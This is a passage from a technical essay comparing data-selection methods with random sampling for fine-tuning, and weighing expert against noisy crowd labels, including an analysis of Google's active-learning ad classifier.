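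Nguyen and He acknowledge that they have no theory of why word frequencies should identify useful examples and that they have not tried the method on more complex tasks such as generating text.

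## Difficulty scores compared with random sampling

On smaller models, subsets with the highest EL2N scores often did worse than random ones, and Nguyen and He's word-based method usually beat random selection by less than a point. Researchers have since repeated the comparison on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on pools of up to 5.8 million examples, and random selection still usually does as well as the alternatives. The clearest exceptions are methods that select training examples similar to the test examples.

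### Five scores on three sets of questions

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and the Allen Institute for AI's open model OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They chose sets on which fine-tuning raised accuracy by at least ten points, to ensure the training data was useful.

| Dataset | Subject | Llama 3 8B, before and after | OLMo 2 7B, before and after |
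|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | social situations | 63.3%, 75.5% | 66.5%, 78.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 66.7%, 78.4% | 67.8%, 81.2% |
| CosmosQA | what a short story implies | 60.6%, 85.3% | 74.7%, 88.4% |

They ranked the training examples by five difficulty scores and kept the hardest 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 75%. Two of the scores were the confidence and variability measures from *Dataset Cartography*. A third, perplexity, is high when the model finds a text improbable. The variance of gradients, or VoG, measures how much the influence of the input words on the answer changes during training. The last score, PVI, measures how much the question helps a model to find the answer:

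PVI = log₂ p(answer, given the question) − log₂ p(answer, given nothing)

The two probabilities come from two copies of the model, one fine-tuned with the questions and one fine-tuned without them. If the correct answer gets a probability of 0.8 with the question and 0.2 without it, the PVI is 2. A low or negative PVI means the example is hard.

With most methods, including random selection, accuracy levelled off by the time the subset contained half the data. No difficulty score was best on all three datasets. Variability did well on Social IQa, and VoG was the best of the five scores on the other two. Random selection was competitive at every subset size and often gave the highest accuracy.

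Results from the smallest subsets are weak evidence about the value of the examples, because training lasted only three steps with 1% of CommonsenseQA (about 97 questions) and 24 steps with 10%. Training on the random subsets was equally short, but hard examples may need more steps than typical ones before a model learns anything from them.

### How a ranking can lose a whole kind of input

Suppose a company has 1,000 labelled customer messages, of which 500 are about deliveries, 300 about refunds and 200 about passwords. The password messages all use much the same words, so a model fine-tuned on the full set classifies them easily. The hardest 250 messages might consist of 50 about deliveries, 200 about refunds and none about passwords. A random 250 would contain roughly 125 delivery messages, 75 refund messages and 50 password messages.

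The password messages were easy for a model that had been trained on 200 of them. A new model trained on the hardest 250 examples would have no password messages in its training data, so they might not be easy for it.

Pandia and colleagues think that poor coverage of this kind explains why difficulty scores do badly. To measure it, they ran every training example through the model before fine-tuning and grouped the resulting vectors into clusters. They then compared each cluster's share of the full set (P) with its share of the subset (Q), using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

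JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), with M = (P + Q) ÷ 2

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and ln 2 (about 0.69) if the two sets have no cluster in common. If each subject in the example forms one cluster, P is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and Q for the hardest 250 is (0.2, 0.8, 0), which gives a divergence of 0.16. A random draw of 130, 72 and 48 messages gives 0.0002.

Random subsets had the lowest divergence on every dataset, with both models and at every size. Divergence was also negatively correlated with accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Part of that correlation must come from subset size, since a larger subset resembles the full set more closely and trains a better model. Comparing only subsets of the same size would be a better test.

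Pandia and colleagues also tested coverage more directly by selecting for it. They divided the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples and drew one example at random from each. On the three question sets, this did about as well as random selection, as one would expect if a random draw already covers the data well. Taking the highest-perplexity example from each cluster brought no gain and lowered accuracy in some of the smaller subsets.

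Coverage helped more on a mixed dataset. The next table shows results for OLMo 2 7B trained on 5% and 25% of a 50,000-example sample of Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers on many subjects. BBH tests reasoning, and HumanEval tests the writing of short programs.

| Training data | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.2, 61.7 | 48.8, 48.2 | 36.5, 37.5 |
| Coverage | 62.6, 62.6 | 48.8, 48.4 | 31.8, 40.2 |
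| VoG | 59.6, 61.2 | 46.8, 48.3 | 33.6, 32.3 |
| Variability | 61.8, 61.9 | 49.7, 47.9 | 31.5, 30.6 |
| Full sample | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 |

Across all three tests and five subset sizes, coverage beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons, by an average of 0.7 points. Some of this modest advantage may be noise, since HumanEval has only 164 problems and the 2.7-point gap there amounts to four or five programs. Drawing one example from each cluster also gives small clusters as much weight as large ones, which may help when a few subjects dominate the data.

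The HumanEval results also limit the claim that a fraction of the data is enough. On MMLU and BBH, 5% of the sample matched the full sample, but on HumanEval the best 25% subset scored 5.7 points below it.

Pandia and colleagues suggest that difficulty scores work for classification, where a model needs examples near the boundary between labels, but fail for language models, which must keep more general abilities. The evidence for this is weak. Their own question sets are close to classification, since the model only has to pick one of a few options, and BERT and DistilBERT had already performed worse on ordinary classification tasks when trained on hard subsets than on random ones.

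### Pools of a million examples

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) had already found little benefit from selecting examples from larger pools. They used six methods to choose 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million instructions with answers, and from 440,000 English conversations in WildChat. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B on each selection and on five random draws of the same size.

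This gives 24 comparisons. The selected data beat the best of the five random draws in five of them and did worse than the worst draw in ten. If the methods were no better or worse than random sampling, each of these outcomes would happen about four times, so five wins is about what chance would produce, but ten losses is more.

Coverage seems to matter here as well. One of the six methods picks the examples with the highest loss. When Xia and colleagues first clustered OpenHermes and then took high-loss examples from each cluster, the average score rose by 4.9 points on Llama and 3.2 on Qwen. They had more success with a much simpler rule, clustering the data and choosing by length. On Llama, this beat every random draw from both pools by at least a point, but on Qwen it did no better than random.

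In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) ran a similar control while teaching models to reason in Greek. They scored 62,562 worked solutions for signs of real reasoning, such as checking a step or going back to correct one, and predicted that training on the best-scored quarter would beat training on a random quarter by more than two points.

| Training examples | Choice | Average score |
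|---|---|---|
| 62,562 | all | 69.5 |
| 15,607 | highest scores | 69.5 |
| 15,607 | random | 69.0 |

The prediction failed, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that selection does nothing, but their measurements of noise don't support so firm a conclusion. When they trained another configuration three times, changing only the seed, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. By their formula, detecting a two-point difference with that much noise would take about 100 runs for each training set. The table is consistent with no gain from selection, but also with a gain or loss of several points.

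### Choosing examples that resemble the test

Every selection method first describes the examples and then chooses among them. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with *FTFT*, studies these two steps separately. A method may describe an example by its loss after each pass, its gradient, or its hidden state (the vector the model computes for it). It may then favour difficult examples, a varied set, or examples similar to those of a target task.

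Whether examples were described by gradients or by hidden states affected the selection more than the rule did. Du and colleagues selected 30% of CAD, a collection of online comments labelled for abuse, so two unrelated selections would share about 30% of their examples. When both used gradients, a rule meant to find difficult examples and a rule meant to find relevant ones made selections that shared 79% of their examples. When the difficulty rule used hidden states instead, its selection shared only 26% with the one it had made using gradients.

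The gradient formula behind the GraNd score shows why gradients and hidden states lead to such different choices. For a task with two labels it becomes

g = −y × h ÷ (1 + e^z)

Here h is the hidden state, y is the label (1 or −1), and z measures how far the example lies from the boundary between the labels, with a positive value if the model is right. Two examples with the same label and the same z might have hidden states 10 units apart. Their gradients are only 0.18 units apart if both examples are easy (z = 4), but 5 units apart if both lie on the boundary (z = 0). Easy examples therefore look like near-duplicates when compared by gradient, while borderline ones remain distinct, even though the hidden states are equally far apart in both cases.

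Du and colleagues trained more than 1,200 models, including DeBERTaV3 on WinoGrande and on CAD. Methods based on hidden states did no better than random selection on any task. Methods that select difficult examples became competitive only with more than about 30% of the data. With less data, the models trained on their selections did little better than a model that ignores its input.

Selection did help when the training and test data differed. Du and colleagues trained on CAD and tested on DynaHate, whose examples people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers. The best method was LESS, which selects training examples whose gradients point in the same direction as those of labelled examples from the target task, here DynaHate. The random baseline had no access to those labelled examples. An engineer who has them could also add them to a random training set, which would be a fairer comparison.

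In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage on a much larger scale. They selected 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them. Their method, RDS+, uses the pretrained model to compute a vector for every example. It then cycles through sample questions from the seven target tests, adding the most similar training example for each question in turn. The results below are averages over the seven tests.

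| Selection | Average score |
|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | 36.6 |
| Random | 44.5 |
| Random, with equal numbers from each source | 47.5 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 |

RDS+ also beat balanced random selection at every other size tested. But drawing equally from each source, which needs no model, provided nearly half of RDS+'s gain over plain random selection. More than half of the remaining 3.4 points came from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, where the score rose from 21.8 to 35.2.

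Selecting data for the wrong target can produce lower scores than random selection. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B and a different pool, RDS+ averaged 76.1 over the same seven tests, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection. The RDS+ average fell to 67.3 when Ivison and colleagues instead used questions from Arena Hard, a test of chatbots, as the target. The same change had lowered the average by only half a point on Llama 2, so it is hard to know in advance how closely the sample questions must match the eventual use.

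### Rare examples and minority classes

Random selection represents common kinds of input well, but it can easily miss rare ones. If a dataset contains five examples of an unusual case, a random quarter of the data will contain none of them about 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much image classifiers depend on such cases. They define the memorisation of a training example as

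P(correct label, if the example is in the training set) − P(correct label, if it is not)

One study estimated memorisation scores for ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, by training 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets. About 32% of the images scored at least 0.3, meaning a network was much more likely to label them correctly if it had trained on them. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points. Removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points, so the memorised images were somewhat more useful than average, even though many of them were outliers or had wrong labels.

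Feldman and Zhang also found 1,298 test images that depended strongly on a single training image, usually one that looked very similar. Removing that image from the training set lowered the chance of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points. If a subset left out all of these training images, overall accuracy might fall by as little as 0.4 points, because the test set has 50,000 images. A subset can therefore match the full set's average accuracy and still fail on many unusual inputs.

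This also complicates the case for removing the hardest examples, since some may be rare but valid. Feldman and Zhang worked with images, so rare cases may matter more or less in a text dataset.

Whole classes can disappear too. Only 10% of the comments in CAD are hateful, and LESS selected almost none of them until it kept 90% of the data. Examples with the same label tend to have similar gradients, so when the target sample is mostly harmless comments, LESS tends to select more of them. LESS worked well on such unbalanced data only when Du and colleagues made it keep the original ratio of labels.

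The original ratio is not always the best one. Vysogorets and colleagues, whose method sets a quota for each class, worked out the ideal quotas for a simple case. Each example is a single number, and the classifier is a threshold that separates two classes. The classes follow bell curves centred on −1 and 1, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. If the training set has equal numbers of both, the threshold with the lowest average error gets 4.8% of the narrow class wrong and 12.1% of the wide one. The two error rates become equal when

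examples of the narrow class ÷ examples of the wide class = 0.5 ÷ 1

With twice as many examples of the wide class, both error rates are 9.1%. This helps the worse-off class but raises the average error from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

The result depends on drawing examples at random within each class. Removing the most typical examples of both classes also deletes more of the narrow class, but it changes the shape of the curves and barely moves the threshold. On CIFAR-100, removing half the images with class quotas raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4%, and average performance fell by less than 6%. Someone who cares about a minority class may therefore need only its label and random sampling, not a score for each example.

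### What selection costs

The table below compares the compute each selection method needs, using Pandia and colleagues' estimates. The unit is one fine-tuning run of three passes over the full set.

| Selection method | Cost of selection | Total cost with training on half the data |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Confidence, variability or VoG | 1 | 1.5 |
| PVI | 2 | 2.5 |

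Coverage selection takes about as much compute as perplexity scoring, plus the compute for clustering. The table leaves out the cost of labels. Choosing a random half of the data would halve that cost, but most difficulty scores would not reduce it, because they are computed from labeled examples. Pandia and colleagues' coverage method also used the answers to compute its vectors, although in principle it could use the questions alone.

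If several models train on the same subset, the number of runs needed to recover the cost of selection is

K = cost of selection ÷ (cost of training on the full set − cost of training on the subset)

For half the data, K is 2 for variability and 4 for PVI when the subset is compared with the full set. But a random half saves the same amount of training compute from the first run, so selecting by difficulty score never takes less total compute than random sampling, however often the subset is reused. The extra compute is justified only if the selected subset gives better accuracy.

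*Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared 11 ways of choosing a coreset, a small subset meant to stand in for the full set, using image classifiers trained from scratch. It counted the time for both selection and training, and let each method use the subset size and number of passes that suited it best. At eight time budgets on each of two datasets, the best strategy was always a simple one: a random subset with equal numbers from each class, a fresh random subset for each pass, or the full set with fewer passes.

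The best result for selection came from Herding, a 2009 method that looks for images whose average matches the average of their class. With 10% of Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs, Herding beat random selection by 3.9 points but took 2.65 times as long. A random 14% of the data would have given the same accuracy, and the time spent on Herding would have been enough to train on a random 30%. Choosing a smaller subset barely shortens selection, because Herding spends more than 95% of its selection time processing the full dataset.

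Liu and Han also found a sign error in a widely used software library's implementation of Herding, which made it pick the farthest image instead of the nearest. Correcting the error raised the accuracy of models trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 by 5.9 points, more than most of the differences between methods that researchers debate.

Selecting data may take less computation for language models, because a pretrained model can describe the examples without further training. Even so, *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) found that popular methods of selecting data for fine-tuning language models use so much computation that they give worse results for a fixed computing budget. It recommends using a small model to choose data for a larger one of the same family. Ivison and colleagues also got good results from smaller selection models. With a full-sized selection model, RDS+ was worth the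 extra computation only when they selected about 326,000 examples or more, far more than most companies have for a single task.

### The case for data frugality

*Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (Wilson, Millard and colleagues, 2026) argues for smaller training sets on environmental grounds. It estimates that researchers trained about 46,000 models on ImageNet between 2017 and 2025. At 0.394 kilowatt-hours per pass and 300 passes per model, this training would have used 5.46 gigawatt-hours of electricity and emitted about 2,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on the world's average emissions for electricity.

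Removing a quarter of the images reduced the energy used in each pass by 24% to 33%, depending on the network. If selecting the images uses as much energy as one full training run, the savings make up for it after three or four later runs. If researchers had shared a reduced ImageNet from the start, they would have saved at least 1.4 gigawatt-hours.

Wilson and colleagues measured those savings with a randomly chosen subset, so the argument for selection again depends on accuracy. They cite better results than Liu and Han found. A method called Dyn-Unc removed 25% of ImageNet without any loss of accuracy and beat random selection at every subset size shown. These figures come from the paper that introduced Dyn-Unc, and Liu and Han did not test it, so it is unclear whether it would still beat random selection after counting the resources that selection uses. Few studies provide the data to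 check this. Of ten papers on selection methods that Wilson and colleagues examined, three gave energy use as a motivation and only one measured the savings.

They acknowledge that a smaller dataset may lack the rare events that matter most for safety, for example in driving, and that cheaper training may lead people to train more models, which would offset some of the savings.

The effort of selecting examples is harder to justify for a typical fine-tuning dataset. Thousands of groups train on ImageNet, so one careful selection could serve all of them, but a company may train on its own labelled examples only a few times. Sharing a reduced version of a public dataset such as MultiNLI would let many groups benefit from one selection, although Tayaranian and colleagues found that the right subset size for one model does not suit another.

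## A few hundred expert labels against 100,000 crowd labels

Selection methods don't correct labels, but a large dataset may need some of its examples only to offset labeling mistakes. In August 2025 Google reported that a few hundred labels from experts trained a better classifier for unsafe advertisements than about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. Whether label quality can explain this result depends on how many extra examples it takes to offset wrong labels.

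### What random mistakes cost

*Learning from Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1987) studies the simplest kind of labeling mistake, in which a random process flips each correct binary label independently with the same probability e. Learning remains possible as long as e is below one half, but it takes more examples.

Suppose that 100 reviews are so alike that a model has to give them all the same answer, and that all of them are favourable. With a flip rate of 20%, about 80 reviews have the right label and 20 the wrong one, which leaves a margin of 60. With a flip rate of 40%, the margin is only 20. In general the margin is n(1 − 2e) for n examples, while the random fluctuation in the counts grows with √n. To keep the margin equally clear of the fluctuation, n has to grow in proportion to

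1 ÷ (1 − 2e)²

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, arrived at the same factor for a wide range of training losses. They replace the ordinary loss with a corrected one:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss on the given label − e × loss on the opposite label] ÷ (1 − 2e)

If the model's loss on an example is 0.2 for the correct label and 1.8 for the wrong one, and e = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.33 when the given label is correct and 2.33 when it is wrong. The given label is correct 80% of the time, so the average is 0.2, exactly the loss on the correct label. The correction removes the bias but makes the losses vary more, because it divides by 1 − 2e. In Natarajan and colleagues' bound, the part of the error that shrinks with more data is proportional to 1 ÷ ((1 − 2e)√n), which again gives the factor above.

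| Flip rate | Examples needed, compared with correct labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

At the error rates of most crowd-labelled datasets, relatively few extra labels are therefore enough to offset random mistakes, which do serious damage only when the error rate is close to one half. The flip rate would have to be about 47% for 100,000 labels to be worth no more than 450 correct ones.

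### How long a pretrained model resists wrong labels

A pretrained model learns correct labels faster than wrong ones. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT to find names of people, places and organisations in news text after scrambling up to half of the labels. They distinguish three phases. First the model fits the data, and its scores on the training and validation examples rise together. The scores then barely change for several passes through the data. Finally the model memorises the wrong labels, which raises its training score and lowers its validation score.

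During the settling phase, BERT gives most of the mislabelled words their correct labels. With 30% of the labels scrambled, its validation score in this phase was 0.9% lower than with clean data. The phase gets shorter as the share of wrong labels rises, and it did not appear in a network of the same design that started from random weights. Mislabelled words keep a high loss throughout the phase, so a simple clustering of the losses identified them with an F1 score above 90%. Swayamdipta and colleagues rely on the same delay in fitting wrong labels when they use low confidence to find labelling errors.

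An engineer can use the lag by stopping training before memorisation begins. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* on news topics and film reviews with randomly changed labels, and on Hausa and Yorùbá news headlines labelled by simple rules. They chose the stopping point using validation labels with the same kind of mistakes as the training labels, because someone with few clean labels may have none to spare for validation.

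| Dataset | Wrong labels | Accuracy with correct labels | With wrong labels, stopped early | With wrong labels, trained to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 40%, random | 94.4 | 92.4 | 84.5 |
| AG News | 70%, random | 94.4 | 85.5 | 43.8 |
| IMDb | 40%, random | 94.0 | 85.9 | 65.1 |
| Yorùbá headlines | 33%, from rules | 74.5 | 64.7 | 63.9 |
| Hausa headlines | 50%, from rules | 83.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 |

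Much of BERT's robustness to wrong labels on AG News comes from having more training data than the task needs. When the mistakes are spread evenly over k − 1 wrong labels, 1 − 2e becomes 1 − ke ÷ (k − 1). AG News has four classes, so with 70% wrong labels this factor is 0.067. Multiplying its square by the 108,000 training items shows that they are equivalent to about 480 correctly labelled ones. That is still plenty for an easy task, since Pecher and colleagues' small models matched prompted ones on AG News with 40 labels.

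### Mistakes that follow a rule

Early stopping protected BERT from random label errors but did not help with the Hausa headlines, which were labeled by keyword rules. One rule, for example, used a list of African countries and their capitals to identify headlines for the class "Africa". A rule that looks for Nigerian names would label a headline about a Nigerian election "Nigeria", even if the correct class is "politics". Zhu and colleagues found that this confusion was common in the Hausa data, where most headlines labeled "Nigeria" belonged to other classes.

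Such mistakes do not cancel out. Among a thousand headlines about Nigerian elections, the rule gives nearly all the same wrong label, whereas random errors would leave "politics" as the most common one. Adding headlines labelled this way only makes the wrong answer look more certain, just as more data does not dilute the shortcuts that Gardner and colleagues studied. There is also no reason to expect the model to learn these labels late, because "mentions Nigeria" is an easy pattern.

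The losses support this explanation. When Zhu and colleagues stopped training on AG News with 70% random mistakes, a mislabelled item had a higher loss than a correctly labelled one in more than 90% of random pairs. On the Hausa and Yorùbá headlines, the losses of the two groups overlapped much more. Four established methods for handling wrong labels also helped little, raising accuracy by less than four points with random mistakes and less than 1.5 points with the rules, although two of them received the true error rates, which an engineer would normally have to estimate.

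The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rules. The Hausa training set has only 2,045 headlines, averaging ten words each. If half of its labels were wrong at random, it would be about as useful as 280 correct labels, so accuracy might have fallen noticeably then too. Zhu and colleagues did not test this. The theory offers little guidance, because the classical results assume that mistakes do not depend on an example's content. *Learning with Noisy Labels* allows a different flip rate for each class, but not for each kind of text. *Label Noise* (2024) describes mistakes that depend on both the input and the correct label as the most general case, and notes that theorists have mostly studied it for two classes.

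Human annotators probably make both random and systematic mistakes. A tired worker clicks the wrong button at random, and a worker who has misunderstood the instructions gets the same kind of example wrong every time.

### Flipped labels in GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) extends the experiments to models that write their answers as text: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (half a billion) and Llama-2 (seven billion). Its sentiment test used 10,000 Yelp reviews for training and 1,000 for testing, and compared flipped labels with typing errors in about a tenth of the words in the affected reviews.

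| Model | Clean data | 20% of labels flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | Typing errors in 40% of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |

Typing errors changed accuracy by less than half a point, or five reviews out of 1,000. A review with "fodo" in place of "food" still expresses the same opinion, so its label is correct. Flipping 40% of the labels brought Qwen2's accuracy close to the 50% that guessing would give.

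Llama-2's figures rise and fall without a pattern, and its best result came with 30% of the labels wrong. Each figure in the table comes from a single run. Three more Llama-2 runs with 40% flipped labels, differing only in the seed, scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The four runs, including the one in the table, average 72.9%, slightly below GPT-2's 75.5%, so they do not support the paper's conclusion that larger models withstand wrong sentiment labels better. Qwen2's smooth decline is also less certain than it looks, since there are no repeat runs to show how much its accuracy varies.

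For GPT-2, the 75.5% comes from flipping the labels of examples chosen for their influence on the model. Flipping the same number at random gave 82.3%, so the damage depends on which labels are wrong as well as on the error rate.

On two other tasks, the researchers replaced correct answers with unrelated ones. Qwen2's F1 score on SQuAD questions fell from 68.0 to 49.7 when 40% of the answers were wrong. In English-to-French translation, replacing 40% of the French sentences lowered Llama-2's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, only from 52.0 to 50.4. Because the replacements were random, the wrong pairs probably contain no pattern for the model to learn.

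### How Google's classifier chooses its examples

Google checks advertisements for content that breaks its policies, such as clickbait. According to Google, its older classifiers often needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of violating examples, and a policy change can make old labels useless. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a way to retrain with far fewer labels.

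Their method is a form of active learning, in which a model's current predictions determine which unlabelled examples people label next. Unlike pruning by difficulty, it can reduce the labelling bill, because a model's guesses take the place of the missing labels. Google's version works as follows:

1. A general language model receives a description of the policy and a question such as "Is this ad clickbait?", and labels a very large number of ads. Fewer than 1% of the ads in ordinary traffic are clickbait, and the model misses many of those.
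2. Software groups the ads that the model called clickbait into clusters of similar ads, and does the same separately for the ads it called benign. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model is probably confused.
3. Within each overlap, the software finds pairs of ads that are very similar but received different labels, and sends them to human experts. If there are too many pairs, it gives priority to those that cover more of the range of ads.
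4. The software splits the experts' labels at random into one part for fine-tuning and one for evaluation.
5. The fine-tuned model labels the ads again, and the cycle repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

The method selects difficult pairs from many places along the boundary between the two classes, where similar ads get different answers. Pandia and colleagues had found that selecting examples by difficulty score alone often leaves out whole kinds of input.

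### Cohen's kappa

Krause and Chang do not measure accuracy, because even policy experts disagree about some ads and there may be no single correct label. They use Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of examples on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

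Suppose that an expert and a model each mark 40 out of 100 ads as clickbait. They agree on 30 clickbait ads and 50 benign ones, so pₒ is 0.80. By chance they would both say "clickbait" on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the ads and both say "benign" on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so pₑ is 0.52 and

κ = (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

The correction matters most when one class is rare. If an expert marks 5 out of 100 ads as clickbait and a model labels every ad benign, their labels match on 95% of the ads. But pₑ is also 0.95, so kappa is 0.

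### Results with two small Gemini models

Krause and Chang fine-tuned two versions of Gemini Nano, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, on an easier and a harder policy task. The loop ran for six rounds on the easier task and five on the harder one. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 crowd labels per task, about 95% of them "benign". The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

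| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 3.25B model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 3.25B model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 1.8B model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1.8B model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |

Training on expert labels instead of crowd labels raised the larger model's agreement with the experts by 56% on the easier task and 65% on the harder one. The smaller model did as well with a few hundred expert labels as with 100,000 crowd labels, but its scores were so low that it may have been too weak for the tasks whatever the training data.

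Krause and Chang report 250 training examples for the harder task and, in different places, 450 or about 400 for the easier one. They call this a reduction of three orders of magnitude, but 100,000 is only about 220 to 400 times as many. They also mention a reduction of up to four orders of magnitude for larger models in production, but give no results. Evaluation used another 250 expert labels for the easier task and 150 for the harder one. Two experts rated each ad, so training and evaluation together took about 1,300 expert judgements for the easier task and 800 for the harder one. Both expert sets were still cheaper to label than the crowd set if an expert judgement costs less than 77 times as much as a crowd label.

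In Krause and Chang's experience, expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only if agreement between the experts exceeds 0.8. On the harder task, agreement was only 0.78 and the larger model still improved, so 0.8 is at best a rule of thumb. They report no experiment with much lower agreement.

### Three changes at once

The expert-labelled and crowd-labelled sets differ in label quality, choice of ads and class balance. About 40% of the ads in the expert sets were violations, compared with 5% in the crowd sets. The selection method causes much of this difference, because every pair of ads it sends to the experts contains one that the model classified as a violation.

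Random mistakes could not have made the crowd labels so weak, although the post's title suggests label quality as the explanation. If crowd workers and experts each mark 40% of the ads as violations, a kappa of 0.59 means that they disagree on about 20% of them. At that error rate, 100,000 labels would be as useful as about 36,000 correct ones. On the harder task, with 28% disagreement, they would be as useful as about 19,000. The error rate on ordinary ads is probably lower, since Krause and Chang measured disagreement on ads chosen for being confusing. If crowd workers misread a policy, their mistakes would be systematic and do more harm than this calculation allows for.

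Even systematic mistakes in the crowd labels cannot fully explain why the model trained on them did worse. The crowd workers agreed with the experts slightly more than the best fine-tuned model did, at 0.59 against 0.56 on the easier task and 0.41 against 0.38 on the harder one. A model that imitated the crowd perfectly would therefore have beaten the model trained on expert labels, but the larger model trained on crowd labels reached only 0.36 and 0.23.

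Class balance is a strong candidate explanation. A model trained on data with 5% violations learns that violations are rare and flags few ads, but 40% of the test ads were violations. In the example above, the model flagged 40 ads and 30 of them were violations, for a kappa of 0.58. If it flagged only the 15 ads it scored highest and 14 were violations, its kappa would drop to 0.37, even though its ranking of the ads stayed the same. That drop is as large as the gap between the two training sets on the easier task. An engineer could remove the drop without any new labels by lowering the model's threshold for flagging an ad. But the smaller model's results count against this explanation, because a better balance should have helped that model too.

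*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from another Google classifier, which looks for ads that become offensive next to a particular search. One example is an ad for a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone searching for dresses for an eight-year-old's graduation. Repeating the rare offensive cases when training an earlier version of the classifier brought only marginal benefits, because this also repeated the wrong labels among them. Balance may therefore help much less when the labels for the rare class are poor. That classifier was small and simple, so the finding may not carry over to Gemini.

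Searching for confusing ads also finds enough violations to learn from. The expert sets contained roughly 100 to 180 violations. A random sample of 450 ads would contain about 22 if 5% of ads were violations, and fewer than five at the rate in ordinary traffic. Tänzer and colleagues found that BERT needed about 25 examples of a rare type of name before it predicted that type at all, and about 100 before its score levelled off. A fair random baseline would therefore have experts label equal numbers of ads drawn at random from those the model flagged and those it did not.

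Krause and Chang don't report two other comparisons that would have needed no new labels. They had already used crowd labels for the expert-rated ads to measure the crowd's agreement, and fine-tuning on those ads with the crowd's labels would have isolated the effect of label quality. They could also have fine-tuned on a subset of the 100,000 crowd labels, which include about 5,000 violations, enough for a training set of 12,500 ads with the same 40% share of violations as the expert sets.

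#### A test made of borderline ads

The test ads came from the same selection process as the expert training sets, so they were in-distribution for the models trained on expert labels. The models trained on crowd labels had learned from a different mix of ads. The results are weak evidence of performance on ordinary traffic, where most ads are easy and false alarms can outnumber real violations even when the false-alarm rate is low.

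The tests were also small. The standard error of kappa is roughly

√(pₒ(1 − pₒ) ÷ n) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

This comes to about 0.05 for the larger model on 250 ads and 0.08 on 150. The gain of 0.20 on the easier task is therefore unlikely to be chance. The gain of 0.15 on the harder task is larger in percentage terms but only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference. Krause and Chang give one score for each combination of model and dataset and do not report variation between runs. Disagreement among experts adds further uncertainty. A fixed number of ratings can go towards more test items or more raters per item, and *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) presents a method for choosing between the two.

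#### Few human labels, many training examples

Google's other classifier also started with a modest number of human labels. Kumar and colleagues collected several thousand labelled borderline cases by searching for ads similar to known offensive ones. They fine-tuned a large Gemini model on their human-labelled data and used it to label billions more examples. They then trained a much smaller model, fast enough for live traffic, only on Gemini's labels. In a live test, the smaller model reduced the number of offensive ads shown by more than 80% compared with the earlier classifier.

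People labelled few examples, but the final model still trained on a very large dataset. The approach suits a company that needs a small, fast model. Gemini Nano's 1.8-billion-parameter version gained nothing from expert labels alone, and Krause and Chang did not test whether a larger model could have taught this version.

### Cleaning labels or buying more

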